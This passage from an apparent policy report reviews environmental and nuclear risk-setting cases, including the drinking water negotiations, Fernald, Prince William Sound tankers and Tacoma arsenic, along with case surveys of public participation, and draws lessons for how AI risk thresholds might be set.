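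The negotiators based the limits of 80 and 60 on what treatment plants could achieve at a tolerable cost, not on an acceptable cancer risk. The law required EPA to set a health goal at which nobody would be harmed, which meant zero for chloroform and several other by-products, and then an enforceable limit as close to that goal as was feasible, taking cost into account. The members judged that 80 and 60 would protect public health on current information. They settled on these limits without first agreeing how dangerous the by-products were, which is encouraging for AI thresholds, where experts also disagree widely about the size of the risk. But they could do so only because the law gave them a basis for the limits that didn't depend on settling that question.

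One negotiator represented small, mostly rural suppliers, who had never accepted that a rule was needed. He walked out after the other members rejected his proposals. His group appealed to Congress, and in 1994 the Senate adopted amendments that eased the burden on small suppliers, although the bill later failed for unrelated reasons. The National Academies took this as a warning that people who join a negotiation reluctantly will trust it less if someone else does better by leaving.

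Data collection did not begin until July 1997, more than four years after the committee had asked for it. About 300 suppliers then took monthly samples for 18 months. Meanwhile, Congress had ordered EPA to finish the first-stage rule by November 1998, so the data came too late, as EPA admitted in *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1998). EPA convened a new committee of 17, this time with chemical and equipment makers as full members, which worked from other evidence that had appeared since 1994. The committee recommended keeping the limits of 80 and 60, and EPA did so. EPA still could not conclude that the by-products caused cancer in people, although several studies had found a small association. The chlorine industry sued over the health goal of zero for chloroform, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in 2000.

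Congress wanted the second stage by May 2002, but EPA issued it in January 2006, almost 13 years after the negotiators had agreed to have one. EPA dropped the provisional limits of 40 and 30 and kept the first-stage numbers, but required every sampling point to meet them. Suppliers could previously offset high readings in one neighbourhood with low readings in another.

| Stage | Trihalomethanes (micrograms per litre) | Haloacetic acids (micrograms per litre) | How the limit applied |
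| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 rule | 100 | None | Yearly average, larger systems only |
| First stage, agreed 1993, final 1998 | 80 | 60 | Yearly average across each system, small systems included |
| Provisional second stage, agreed 1993 | 40 | 30 | Larger systems using surface water |
| Second stage, final 2006 | 80 | 60 | Yearly average at each sampling point |

### The uranium plant at Fernald

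The Fernald plant, northwest of Cincinnati, processed uranium for nuclear weapons from the early 1950s until 1989. It left contaminated soil, buildings and waste pits above an aquifer that supplies the region's drinking water. In the 1980s, neighbours learned that the plant had been releasing uranium dust and that some wells were contaminated, and few of them trusted its owner, the US Department of Energy. In 1993 the department, the EPA and Ohio's environmental agency set up the Fernald Citizens Task Force, which included neighbours, local officials and workforce representatives. John Applegate, a law professor, chaired it.

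The agencies asked the task force how people should use the land in future, how clean it should be, where the waste should go and what to do first. These questions depend on one another. Soil that is safe for someone who walks across it once a week may be unsafe for a family that farms it, so the cleanup level depends on the use. A stricter level means digging up more soil and finding somewhere to put it. Analysts worked out the volumes and costs for different choices, and a consultant turned the results into a board game in which members had to move the waste around the site or off it.

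Many residents at first wanted everything removed, but they came to see that this would mean sending enormous quantities of slightly contaminated soil past other people's homes to disposal sites in western states. In July 1995 the task force recommended restoring the aquifer to drinking water standards, ruling out farming and housing on the site, removing the most dangerous material, and keeping the much larger volume of lightly contaminated soil and rubble in an engineered on-site disposal cell. The agencies broadly followed this advice. The main cleanup ended in 2006, the cell holds about 3 million cubic yards, and the site is now a nature preserve.

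At Fernald, the people with most reason to be afraid accepted a permanent waste store next to their homes once they could see the burden the alternative would place on others, whereas critics of public participation, such as Margolis, expect frightened people to insist on "better safe than sorry". But the Fernald group was small and had spent some two years on the problem, and a larger public might not have followed the same reasoning. The Department of Energy used a similar group at Hanford, its weapons site in Washington State. The National Research Council reports that the group's members linked possible cleanups to possible land uses and identified the outcomes that the department's environmental study should cover. They influenced what the analysts studied but did not set a level.

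### Oil tankers in Prince William Sound

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Afterwards loaded tankers had to sail with escort tugs and wait out high winds, but people disagreed about whether the tugs were good enough. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council, which represents communities and groups affected by the spill, had admired the powerful tractor tugs at an oil terminal in Shetland in 1990 and had wanted them for Alaska ever since, according to its *Chronology of Prevention and Response Tugs*. State regulators were pressing the shipping companies to improve the escorts, but the companies doubted that new vessels would help. Merrick, van Dorp and colleagues (2002) recall in *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment* that earlier safety studies in the Sound had led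 to disputes between the two sides' experts.

In 1995 five shipping companies proposed a single study that all the parties would oversee. Its steering committee consisted of the companies, the citizens' council, the state environment department, the Coast Guard and the escort service. At first the two sides chose separate experts, as before. The companies chose Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian firm that certifies ships, and the council hired an academic adviser, who brought in a colleague from another university. After the first meeting the committee merged the two groups into one team. The team's joint report, Det Norske Veritas' *Prince William Sound, Alaska Risk Assessment Study* (1996), describes how the council and the companies shared the cost, and how an independent coordinator dealt with the contractors so that no member could influence them privately. Decisions at every stage had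 to be unanimous. When members feared losing track of the modelling, they arranged a two-day course in risk analysis.

The analysts calculated the chance of an accident by adding up, over every situation a tanker might be in, the product of three probabilities:

P(accident) = Σ P(situation) × P(incident | situation) × P(accident | incident, situation)

A situation is a combination of conditions such as wind, ice, nearby traffic and the number of escorts, and an incident is a mechanical failure or a human error. The team simulated 25 years of traffic in five-minute steps to estimate how often each situation arises. Accidents were too rare to estimate the other probabilities directly, so the team showed experienced captains, pilots and engineers pairs of situations that differed in one respect, for example with and without ice in the shipping lane, and asked which was more likely to end in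 an accident, and by how much. The team then used the companies' breakdown records to convert these relative judgments into probabilities.

The committee changed this analysis. It rejected worldwide accident statistics as unrepresentative of the Sound. At first it wanted to know only how much oil would be spilled, but it later decided that any tanker accident mattered. Members challenged the results at monthly meetings and were sometimes right, as when the simulation had the traffic rules wrong.

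The findings surprised people on all sides, most of whom had believed that the likeliest accident was a grounding in the narrows near the port or at the entrance to the Sound. In the model, such groundings made up about 15 per cent of expected accidents, while collisions in and near the port made up 60 per cent. Most of those collisions were with fishing boats too small to pierce a tanker's hull. Much of the expected oil loss came from escort tugs hitting loaded tankers while returning to port. Closing the waterway more often in bad weather, as some people had proposed, would have raised the risk by causing congestion.

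The committee knew that its members tolerated risk differently, so it asked the contractors to rank possible improvements instead of setting an acceptable level of risk. The accepted risk would be whatever remained after the parties had adopted the measures they could agree on. AI developers could do something similar with safeguards, but the tankers were going to sail in any case, and ranking improvements to an existing activity is easier than deciding whether to start a new one.

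All the parties accepted the results. The contractors estimated that measures taken since 1989 had already cut accident frequency by 75 per cent, and that the changes following the study would remove 68 per cent of the remainder, for a total reduction of 92 per cent. These figures come from the model, and the team lacked the time and money to estimate their uncertainty. Merrick and colleagues were also describing their own work. Interviews by the policy researcher George Busenberg, whom they quote, are better evidence for the process. All ten participants he interviewed for a 1999 article said that the committee had gained a better understanding of the technical questions.

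The shipping companies stationed a stronger tug at the entrance to the Sound, and the Coast Guard began managing encounters between tankers and fishing boats. Although the study also found that the existing tugs could save a disabled tanker in the narrows, the companies went ahead with two tractor tugs there, which cost $30 million. The contractors attributed this decision to unspecified "other considerations". Outside pressure may have contributed, since the state had required the companies to submit a proposal for better escorts within 60 days of the final report. Some disagreement remained, and the citizens' council (PWSRCAC) later argued in its *Tanker Escorting Briefing Booklet* for keeping two tugs per tanker even after ships had double hulls, because double hulls do not prevent human error.

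### The American nuclear safety goals

Of the four cases, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals come closest to a risk threshold for AI, but they involved the least deliberation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Commission tried to state how safe nuclear power plants should be. In 1981 it held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, the first on the general issues and the second on draft goals. It published a proposal for comment in February 1982, revised it, and in March 1983 adopted the goals for a two-year trial, in which staff would compare them with risk studies of real plants. It issued the final policy in August 1986.

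The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first said that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of the people around it, then defined "significant" in numbers. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit was 5 in 10 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year.

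The Commission chose the 0.1 per cent figure by judgement rather than calculation. It thought the figure low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason for concern, and acknowledged that a somewhat higher one would not necessarily be significant. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, most of whom would receive very little radiation. In 1986 the Commission reduced the distance to ten miles, which kept a low average from hiding a higher risk close to the plant. It left sabotage out of the goals, much as its British counterpart does not apply its own numbers to deliberate attacks.

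The goals were aims for the regulator, not limits that each operator had to meet. Over the following years, the Commission and its staff used them to derive a measure that was easier to estimate, a frequency of severe reactor core damage of no more than 1 in 10,000 per year. They could then judge proposed changes to a plant by their effect on that frequency. Koessler and colleagues similarly propose deriving AI capability thresholds from risk thresholds. However, nuclear engineers have event records and detailed plant models that connect core damage to deaths nearby, while connecting AI capabilities to harm is much more speculative.

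The workshops and comment periods brought in a range of professional opinion but gave people living near reactors little role. A resident who read the Federal Register could object to 0.1 per cent but could not easily ask for a different analysis and see the result. The case supports trial periods for numerical goals better than it supports broad participation.

### Features that recur

In every case someone had to make a decision, usually by a deadline. EPA was under a consent decree, the Department of Energy had a legal duty to clean up Fernald, and the tanker companies had to submit a proposal to the state. This gave the participants a reason to compromise and to keep attending. A company that invites outsiders to discuss its AI thresholds but can change its framework whenever it likes gives them less reason to do either.

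Joint control of the evidence also mattered, most visibly in Alaska, where two rival teams merged and no party could defend its position with its own expert. The water negotiators likewise sent all their questions to one technical group, which included the chlorine industry because they needed its knowledge. For AI, most of the relevant evidence about a model belongs to the company that built it. Outside participants would need access to test results, and the right to ask for new tests, before they could do what the Alaskan committee did each month.

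The organisations in charge had also committed to respond. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, EPA had to base its proposal on any consensus as far as the law allowed. In the late 1980s a private company, the Florida Power Corporation, did something comparable when it was looking for a site for a coal-fired power station. It asked eight prominent people, including environmentalists and former officials, to weight the criteria separately from its own staff. According to the National Academies, the staff had put 54 of about 100 points on avoiding wetlands and none on choosing land near areas that were already damaged. The advisers gave those two criteria 15 and 19. After hearing the reasons, the staff changed their weights to 14 and 11. The advisers had suspected that their views would make no difference, but they began to trust the company when they saw the map of candidate sites change.

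The water rule and the nuclear goals both set limits in stages. This lets people agree on a number while they still disagree about the evidence, provided that everyone can rely on the second round. A strict provisional limit, as in the water case, makes the promise of a second round more credible because the reluctant side will want to replace the limit. In that case, however, the promise weakened when the data came years late and the strict limit disappeared.

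An AI version would have to reverse the order, starting with a wide safety margin and relaxing it if the data supported that. A lenient first stage was tolerable for drinking water because a few more years of slight contamination added a small risk for each person, but a lenient first limit on AI help with biological weapons could allow irreversible harm before the second round. Under a strict first limit, however, developers would have a strong incentive to produce reassuring data. Staging also suits only decisions that can be changed later, unlike the permanent burial of waste at Fernald.

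### What single cases cannot settle

Conveners chose some of these disputes because they seemed likely to be settled. The law allows a negotiated rule only where a limited number of interests are affected and consensus is reasonably likely, and EPA's 40 interviews were meant to check for both conditions. The water case is therefore weak evidence about disputes that don't meet them. AI thresholds might well be among those disputes, because the people at risk are too numerous and scattered to be represented by 18 people.

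Cases are selected a second time when people write them up. Organisers and consultants have much more reason to publish an account of a process that ended in agreement than of one that failed. The Alaskan contractors wrote the most detailed description of their own project. The National Academies were more careful. They said they chose their six cases mainly because published accounts were hard to find, and they did not imply that any had succeeded. The National Research Council conceded that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated.

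Even with a full evaluation, it would be hard to show what would have happened without the deliberation. EPA had already suggested regulating by-products in two phases, and raised the removal of organic matter, in a status report of June 1991, more than a year before the negotiators met. The negotiators added the data-collection rule, the provisional limits and the signatures of organisations that might otherwise have gone to court. Those are real gains, but EPA might have set limits close to 80 and 60 without the negotiators.

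Agreement is also weak evidence that a level is right. Everyone on the Alaskan committee accepted accident estimates for which nobody had calculated the margin of error, and large spills are so rare that decades without one would fit several different estimates. Experience can't confirm the nuclear goals either, since no one can observe a risk of 5 in 10 million. Researchers can more easily measure whether participants kept their agreements, how long the decisions took and how many ended in court. On those measures, the overall record of negotiated rules is more disputed than the drinking water case suggests.

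## Cases where the process stalled, was overtaken or was distrusted

Some failed American processes are documented because people complained about them loudly enough. The fault was sometimes in the analysis, sometimes in how people took part, and sometimes in the link between the participants' work and the decision. The National Research Council's five criteria from 1996 cover the analysis and the participation, but not that link.

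### Arsenic and jobs in Tacoma

In 1983 EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, asked the people of Tacoma, Washington, to help him weigh the cancer risk from a copper smelter against the about 575 jobs it provided. Asarco's smelter processed Philippine ore rich in arsenic, which causes lung cancer, and released almost a quarter of the arsenic entering the country's air. Residents had known about the problem for a decade. According to Crosscut's *Memories of toxic rain in Ruston* (2010), health officials in the early 1970s found arsenic in the playground dust of a school on Vashon Island, across the water, and high levels in children's blood. The regional air agency proposed the country's first arsenic emission standard in 1973. Asarco answered that it could not cut emissions much further without shutting down, and in 1978 it won a five-year exemption.

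EPA listed arsenic as a hazardous air pollutant in 1980 but proposed no limits until a court forced it to. New York State sued, and in January 1983 a federal judge gave the agency until 11 July to propose them, according to EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Standards for Inorganic Arsenic* (1986). The Clean Air Act required limits with an "ample margin of safety". This was hard to apply to arsenic, which had no known harmless dose, because a limit that removed all risk would have closed the industries that emitted it.

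EPA estimated the risk from the lung cancer rates of smelter workers, who had breathed a great deal of arsenic, and assumed that the risk fell in proportion to the dose. On that assumption, a person who breathed air containing 1 microgram of arsenic per cubic metre for 70 years faced an extra cancer risk of 0.00295, or about 3 in 1,000. EPA then used a computer model of emissions and weather to estimate the concentration in each neighbourhood, and census data to find how many people lived there. Multiplying the risk per microgram by the concentration and the number of people, then dividing by 70, gave the expected number of cancers per year.

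EPA compared leaving the smelter alone, requiring hoods to catch the fumes that escaped from its converters, and requiring ore almost free of arsenic, which it believed would close the plant. It proposed the hoods, which it calculated would cut the lung cancers caused by the smelter from up to four a year to one. Even then, the most exposed neighbours would have a lifetime risk of between 56 and 920 in 10,000. Spread evenly over 70 years, that is about 1 to 13 in 10,000 a year, compared with the later British ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public.

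The estimates were also unstable. *The Impact of Public Comment on Regulatory Decision-Making*, Erostrom's thesis on the arsenic rule, reports that EPA's estimate fell from 17.4 cancers a year in the background documents for the proposal to 2.9 in its revised analysis. EPA had meanwhile raised its estimate of arsenic's potency by almost half and extended the study area from 368,000 people to 1.8 million, but it had also reduced its estimate of the smelter's emissions from 310 tons a year to 129. When people in Tacoma were weighing their jobs against the cancer risk in the autumn of 1983, EPA had not yet published the lower estimate.

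Ruckelshaus thought that the usual public hearing would not help the public understand the case well enough. His staff held three workshops on the proposal and the risk assessment, advertised on television and in newspapers, and arranged meetings between community leaders and senior officials, including him. More than 100 people then spoke at a three-day hearing in November. Some people wore buttons that read "BOTH", meaning jobs and health. By EPA's account, most speakers supported the hoods as a reasonable compromise between the two, although Erostrom found that nearly 70 per cent of the individual comments at the hearing did not support the proposal as it stood.

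Ruckelshaus had said that for him, in Washington, to tell Tacoma what risk was acceptable would be "at best arrogant and at worst inexcusable". *The New York Times* replied that it was inexcusable to impose such a choice on the residents, and likened the exercise to a Roman emperor deciding a gladiator's fate. Ruckelshaus wrote back that no one in Rome had ever asked the gladiator for his opinion.

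David Doniger, an attorney at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, made a more detailed case in *The Gospel of Risk Management* (Doniger, 1984). He argued that the Clean Air Act did not allow EPA to trade lives against the cost of controls, so the agency was inviting people to discuss something the law had already settled. He also thought the risk estimates were too fragile to justify leaving out available controls, and he could quote Ruckelshaus, who had admitted that nobody knew the low-dose risks of substances like arsenic the way engineers know a satellite's orbit. Finally, he asked why the only choice was between cancer and closing the plant. The government had bought out the residents of Times Beach, Missouri, after dioxin contaminated the town. It could have considered low-interest loans to Asarco for better equipment, or aid for displaced workers and the city.

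Ruckelshaus (1984) defended the process in *Risk in a Free Society*, a speech at Princeton that February, calling it "a qualified success". He said that participants had come away with a better understanding of such decisions, and that local groups had suggested ways to increase protection while keeping the plant open. He denied passing on his duty, saying that the decision was entirely his and that he wanted to hear from people but was "not committed to heed". He regretted that the public discussion had turned uncertain risks into definite numbers of cancer cases. In a Crosscut interview a quarter of a century later, he still thought the process had worked well.

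The new options support both men's views, because they show that residents contributed something useful and that the stark choice between jobs and health came partly from EPA's short list of alternatives. In December 1983, after the workshops and hearings, the agency proposed additional controls for the smelter.

Residents had little effect on the risk analysis itself. Erostrom classified 2,601 comments on the whole arsenic rule, which also covered other smelters and glass factories. About nine in ten were about the risk assessment, and individual citizens made half of those.

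| Subject of comment | Comments asking for a change | Changes made | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 1,475 | 26 | 2% |
| Technical matters, such as emissions, equipment and cost | 177 | 70 | 40% |

The technical comments came mostly from companies and officials, who had the emissions and cost data. A manager at the copper company Phelps Dodge told Erostrom that industry focused on technical points because EPA could hardly ignore factual corrections. Requests to weaken the rule succeeded more than twice as often as requests to strengthen it. The counts are rough, since many people sent the same comment and some comments deserved to fail. EPA never published the technical comments on the Tacoma smelter, so the 70 changes relate to other plants. Still, the workshops had prepared citizens to argue about the part of the rule that comments were least likely to change.

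Ruckelshaus never issued a decision on the Tacoma smelter. On 27 June 1984 Asarco announced that it would stop smelting copper there within a year, and the smelter closed in March 1985. Some people blamed the cost of arsenic controls and others blamed cheap foreign copper. EPA shelved the Tacoma standard, and its final rule of August 1986 required new converter controls at one of the country's other 14 copper smelters, down from six in the original proposal.

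EPA also based its cancer estimates entirely on lung cancer from breathing arsenic, leaving out the harm from contaminated soil that residents had worried about since the playground tests. Some commenters wanted the agency to clean up the soil, but Erostrom had to class their requests as outside the rule. Asarco later sampled the soil at 3,570 properties around the smelter under EPA's supervision and replaced it at 2,436 of them, according to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Tacoma Smelter Plume*.

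Applying the 1996 criteria would have shown that the missing soil study was a failure to get the right science, and that the workshops started too late, after EPA had already chosen its options and its preferred answer. It would not have helped anyone foresee the closure. A company that controls the hazardous activity can make a public decision irrelevant by changing its plans. An AI developer could change its plans much faster than a smelter owner, by releasing or replacing a model while a panel was still discussing it.

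### The incinerator at East Liverpool

In East Liverpool, Ohio, the decision came before most of the analysis. Planning for a hazardous-waste incinerator on a 20-acre site beside the Ohio River began in 1980. Some early studies estimated air pollution and risk, and years of permit disputes and appeals followed. The operator, Waste Technologies Industries, built the plant between 1990 and 1992. EPA began a new formal risk assessment only in 1992, and test burns started at the end of that year.

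The assessment first covered the cancer risk from routine chimney emissions, which people might breathe or take in through water and local food. After outside review, EPA added other illnesses, ecological damage, breakdowns and transport accidents. In the draft results, a nearby resident's cancer risk was below 1 in a million and the other risks were low. The National Research Council described the studies as detailed and extensive, but some residents suspected that scientists might be "fudging" the data.

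Emissions depend on how well a particular incinerator burns its waste, so proponents argued that an effective assessment was possible only once the plant was running. Opponents replied that nobody would refuse the company permission to operate after it had spent so much on construction. They called the plant "a done deal" and saw the assessment as a way to justify it.

Each side had a point, and splitting the decision could have reconciled them. Before construction, the parties could have discussed whether the town should have an incinerator and agreed on what emission levels in the test burns would stop it from operating. Developers of AI models face the same difficulty, because they can test a model's capabilities fully only after paying to train it. An outside group that first sees the results at that point also has good reason to suspect that the release has already been decided.

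Many of the objections in East Liverpool concerned matters outside the assessment. Some people opposed incineration in general because they thought it encouraged industry to keep making hazardous chemicals. At an EPA review meeting in December 1993, a Greenpeace representative asked how the study would account for pollution already in the bodies of the African American residents closest to the plant. A resident pointed out that a local power company had bought the right to emit more pollution from another region. The Council considered these requests for a fuller analysis legitimate. It also recognised that some people made them because they objected to any incinerator and the formal process gave them no other way to say so. A better estimate of this incinerator's emissions would have done little to resolve their objections.

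In a letter to EPA that month, the city's Board of Health asked for a different kind of evidence, regular monitoring of air, soil and crops throughout the community. It warned that an assessment based on "only theoretical assumptions" had little chance of public support. Monitoring would have let residents check the experts' predictions against measurements, but it detects a problem only after exposure has begun.

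The criteria fit East Liverpool almost perfectly. The science was competent but dealt with too few of the disputed questions, and most of the participation came too late to affect them. This fit is weak evidence that the criteria can predict failure, because the Council's committee studied the case while writing them.

### The Common Sense Initiative and the dioxin reassessment

The disputes in Tacoma and East Liverpool each concerned a particular plant, but EPA's Common Sense Initiative had no single decision to make. Carol Browner, then the agency's administrator, launched it in 1994 to replace rules written pollutant by pollutant with plans for whole industries. The six she chose were car manufacturing, computers and electronics, iron and steel, metal finishing, oil refining, and printing. For each industry, a group of company managers, environmentalists, trade unionists, community representatives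 and state officials looked for "cleaner, cheaper, smarter" approaches and had to make its recommendations by consensus.

When EPA ended the initiative in 1998, the groups had run a number of projects but had changed few of the agency's rules. Congress's auditors had reviewed the initiative in 1997 and blamed its limited results on slow data collection, the difficulty of agreeing on large questions and the members' uneven technical knowledge. They told EPA to define the groups' purpose and working methods more clearly. The metal finishers achieved the most, agreeing in 1998 on voluntary targets for reducing pollution. Defenders of the initiative could point to that agreement and to better working relations between old opponents.

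The consensus rule gave every member a veto, and nothing happened if a group failed to agree, so a member who preferred the existing rules could wait. The drinking water negotiators also sought consensus, but EPA was under a court-approved deadline to propose a rule with or without them. The initiative's broad membership would have scored well on the criterion of getting the right participation. The committee's principle that the decision should determine the work would have given better warning, because EPA would have had to ask what the decision was. A standing forum on AI thresholds would have the same weakness if each large developer had a veto and no government was waiting for an answer.

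The dioxin reassessment stalled for a related reason. In 1995, EPA's outside scientific advisers sent the most important chapters of its long 1994 draft back for revision. EPA issued another draft in 2000, and in 2006 a National Academies committee criticised its treatment of uncertainty. In 2012, 21 years after starting, EPA published its conclusions on harms other than cancer but put off the cancer part, which contained the old dispute about low doses.

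EPA had some reason to be patient, since it would use the estimates in many rules and any error would carry into all of them. But this wide use also made the work hard to finish. The National Research Council classed assessments like the one for dioxin as generic, meaning that they serve many decisions rather than one. With no particular decision waiting, nobody could say how much certainty would be enough. Reviewers could always find something to improve, and companies that would face stricter limits gained from each delay.

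The criterion of getting the science right could even have made this worse, because it sets a high standard but no stopping point. Deliberation might have helped if the parties had used it to ask what each regulator should do under either assumption about low doses, since the answer may have been the same for some decisions. AI risk models are also generic in this sense if a company or institute writes them before anyone has settled which decision they will inform.

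### When politics overturns the result

The California Comparative Risk Project, which ranked environmental risks, had many of the features that the Council recommended, but its conclusions were overturned in the state's wider politics. Opponents argued that a ranking would be unscientific if it considered certain kinds of risk to human welfare, although the committee thought that breadth was essential.

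The Council accepted that people in a democracy who dislike a decision will seek redress elsewhere, but warned that individual interests destroy the search for agreement if they bypass a process that made extensive efforts to include them. It suggested two protections. An agency could declare in advance that the results would bind it, or the participants could keep meeting after they had reported, to advise on the final decision and monitor its effects, as some communities had done with landfills. The committee had not weighed the pros and cons of either.

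Binding results would conflict with Ruckelshaus's position in Tacoma that he could not delegate the decision. Unlike the workshop participants, who answered to nobody, he answered to the president and Congress. A continuing group fits that kind of accountability more easily, because the official keeps the decision but has to explain it to people who know the evidence and will still be there the following year. Such a group could also object when a company changed its AI thresholds.

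### Where each process failed

| Case | Main failure | Mechanism | Would the 1996 criteria have given warning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tacoma | Analysis and link to the decision | EPA studied too few harms and options, and the company closed the smelter first | Of the narrow analysis, but not of the closure |
| East Liverpool | Participation | The company built the plant before the full risk study | Yes, though the committee knew the case |
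| Common Sense Initiative | Link to the decision | Every member had a veto and there was no deadline | No |
| Dioxin | Analysis | Reviews continued with no particular decision waiting | No, and they might have prolonged the work |
| California | Link to the decision | Opponents won in the wider political system | No |

The criteria would have identified the faults in how people understood the risk, but not most of the problems with who would decide, by what date, and whether anyone could bypass the result. An AI company could meet all five criteria with an excellent consultation and then ignore the result.

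The classification benefits from hindsight, and the same faults occur in processes that succeed. For example, the small water suppliers bypassed the drinking water negotiation by going to Congress, much as opponents of the Californian project turned to politics, but the negotiated limits survived.

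## Comparisons across many environmental cases

Individual cases show how deliberation can help or fail, but not how often. Several research groups have therefore treated published case studies as data. In a case survey, trained readers answer the same questions about every study and turn the answers into scores. Researchers can then check, for example, whether cases with more discussion also ended in better decisions.

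### The 239 American cases

Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, of the research institute Resources for the Future, screened more than 1,800 studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions since 1970 and kept 239. They scored each one on more than 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high, and discarded any score that was only an informed guess. In *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (2001), they judged success by five goals, measured among participants.

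| Goal | Cases with usable evidence | Scored low | Scored high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Educating participants | 117 | 9% | 77% |
| Improving the decision | 172 | 18% | 68% |
| Resolving conflict | 165 | 21% | 61% |
| Bringing public values into the decision | 195 | 15% | 58% |
| Building trust in the agency | 86 | 41% | 45% |

Trust had the worst results, and only 86 of the published accounts contained enough evidence to score it. In this sample, trust stayed low almost as often as it rose, which weakens the argument that participation builds trust.

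The type of process made a large difference. About half the cases were consensus processes, in which a small group tried to reach an agreement that every member could support. These outscored hearings, workshops and ordinary advisory committees on all five goals. This result bears on a concern from 1999, when EPA's own Science Advisory Board asked whether seeking agreement among stakeholders was drawing the agency away from good science. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle 2000) tested this with two measures, one of the decision or what participants contributed to it, and one of participants' own expertise and their access to outside experts.

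| Type of process | Cases scored high for the decision | Cases scored high for technical resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public meetings and hearings | 53% | 39% |
| Advisory committees that did not seek consensus | 63% | 66% |
| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 69% | 85% |
| Negotiation and mediation | 81% | 92% |

Beierle attributes the gap to opponents checking one another's evidence when they have to agree. They hire independent experts or investigate the disputed facts together, and tend to reject weak arguments. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, EPA held public meetings with a tightly controlled agenda, and residents contributed little. At New Bedford, Massachusetts, a consensus group hired its own technical adviser and helped end years of argument over incinerating contaminated material. But consensus processes also tended to last longer, have more money and attract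 more committed people, any of which could explain part of the gap.

The quality scores are also less demanding than a reader might expect. Four of the eight criteria compared the decision with a likely alternative, for instance on whether it achieved the same result for less money. The other four covered whether participants had contributed something, such as local information or a new idea, and Beierle assumed that any such contribution was better than none. Only 18 cases could be scored for cost-effectiveness, and 72 of the 172 overall scores were based on a single criterion. A "high" score often means only that a published account credited the participants with something useful. The scores seldom show whether a decision protected people at a reasonable cost, which someone choosing a limit for a dangerous capability would want to know.

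The success of the consensus groups was mostly limited to their participants. Participants resembled the wider public in income, education and similar traits in only a quarter of all 239 cases with evidence, and the consensus groups were less representative than the open meetings. Only 15 per cent of negotiations and mediations made any effective effort to inform people outside the group. Of the 73 consensus cases that resolved a conflict, 36 per cent did so partly because dissenters were absent or had left, or because the group set aside the hardest issues.

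An agreement negotiated by a small group can meet strong opposition from people outside it. In EPA's negotiation over reformulated petrol, a cleaner fuel meant to reduce city smog, industry, environmental groups and regulators found a solution that was probably cheaper than one EPA would have devised alone. But nobody had consulted the drivers who would pay for it, and at a hearing in Milwaukee they were furious. Near Rochester, New York, an 11-member task force agreed on a plan to control deer numbers. Opponents obtained a court injunction that delayed it, and two households that supported the plan found fake pipe bombs on their property. An AI threshold negotiated by a few companies, officials and safety organisations would carry the same risk of public opposition.

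Beierle and Cayford's *Democracy in Practice* (2002) gives the fullest account of the 239 cases. It identifies participants' motivation and the agency's responsiveness as the other main conditions of success. Beierle had earlier found that it made little difference whether a federal agency or a state or local one was in charge.

### The National Research Council's second review

In 2008 the Council returned to the subject with a panel report, edited by Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern, that addressed the lack of systematic knowledge the 1996 committee had admitted. Its chapter on results, *The Effects of Public Participation*, examines whether more participatory processes do better on quality, legitimacy and capacity, and whether gains on one come at the expense of another. Capacity here means that the people involved, including officials, become better able to handle the next decision.

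The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) concludes that participation "done correctly" improves the quality of federal agencies' environmental decisions. Well-managed participation also makes the decisions more legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect, and so easier to carry out.

The condition makes the finding hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed process was done badly. The finding still has content because the panel listed the practices it had in mind: an agency should be clear about its purpose, start early enough to affect the decision, provide money and staff, commit to using the results, and decide carefully who sets the agenda. *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, highlights the panel's remark that the "power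 to define the questions" is critical and its warning that participation without a commitment to act on it is counterproductive in the long run.

The panel was more cautious about format than Beierle and Cayford. It considered no single method best, since every common format had both succeeded and failed. The two positions are compatible because negotiation did better on average in the 239 cases, but more than half of the public meetings also scored high. Format alone is therefore a poor predictor of how any one process will turn out.

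The panel also kept the central idea from 1996. It advised agencies to alternate between analysis and broad deliberation, state their assumptions openly and allow independent review of the official analysis. This advice rested more on the panel's judgement about how to handle disputed science than on comparisons of agencies that did and did not alternate in this way.

### Three hundred cases from Western democracies

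Jens Newig, Nicolas Jager and their colleagues at Leuphana University in Germany looked beyond the United States and used a different measure of success. They found more than 2,000 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and randomly selected 307 of the 639 that had enough detail to score (Newig, Jager and colleagues 2019, *Learning in participatory environmental governance*). Three people read each case independently. Jager, Newig and colleagues later corrected the total to 305 because two cases had been entered twice.

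The team judged the decision itself, usually a written plan, permit or law, by what it would do to the environment compared with business as usual. The scale runs from −4, close to the worst possible result, to 4, close to the best. This is a better test than satisfaction, since people can be pleased with a weak agreement. But it rewards strictness, so a group that studied the evidence and reasonably decided to tolerate some pollution would get a poor score.

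Participation was generally associated with stronger decisions. Jager, Newig and colleagues (2020), in *Pathways to Implementation*, found the clearest effects where communication was intensive and participants had real power over the decision. These conditions seemed to work by bringing participants' views closer together and making participants more capable of dealing with the problem. The relation was moderate in the 2019 analysis, where a case one standard deviation higher on power for participants was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on environmental strength. In the same cases, more intensive communication was associated with stronger provisions for conservation but not for environmental health, which is closer to the purpose of an AI risk threshold.

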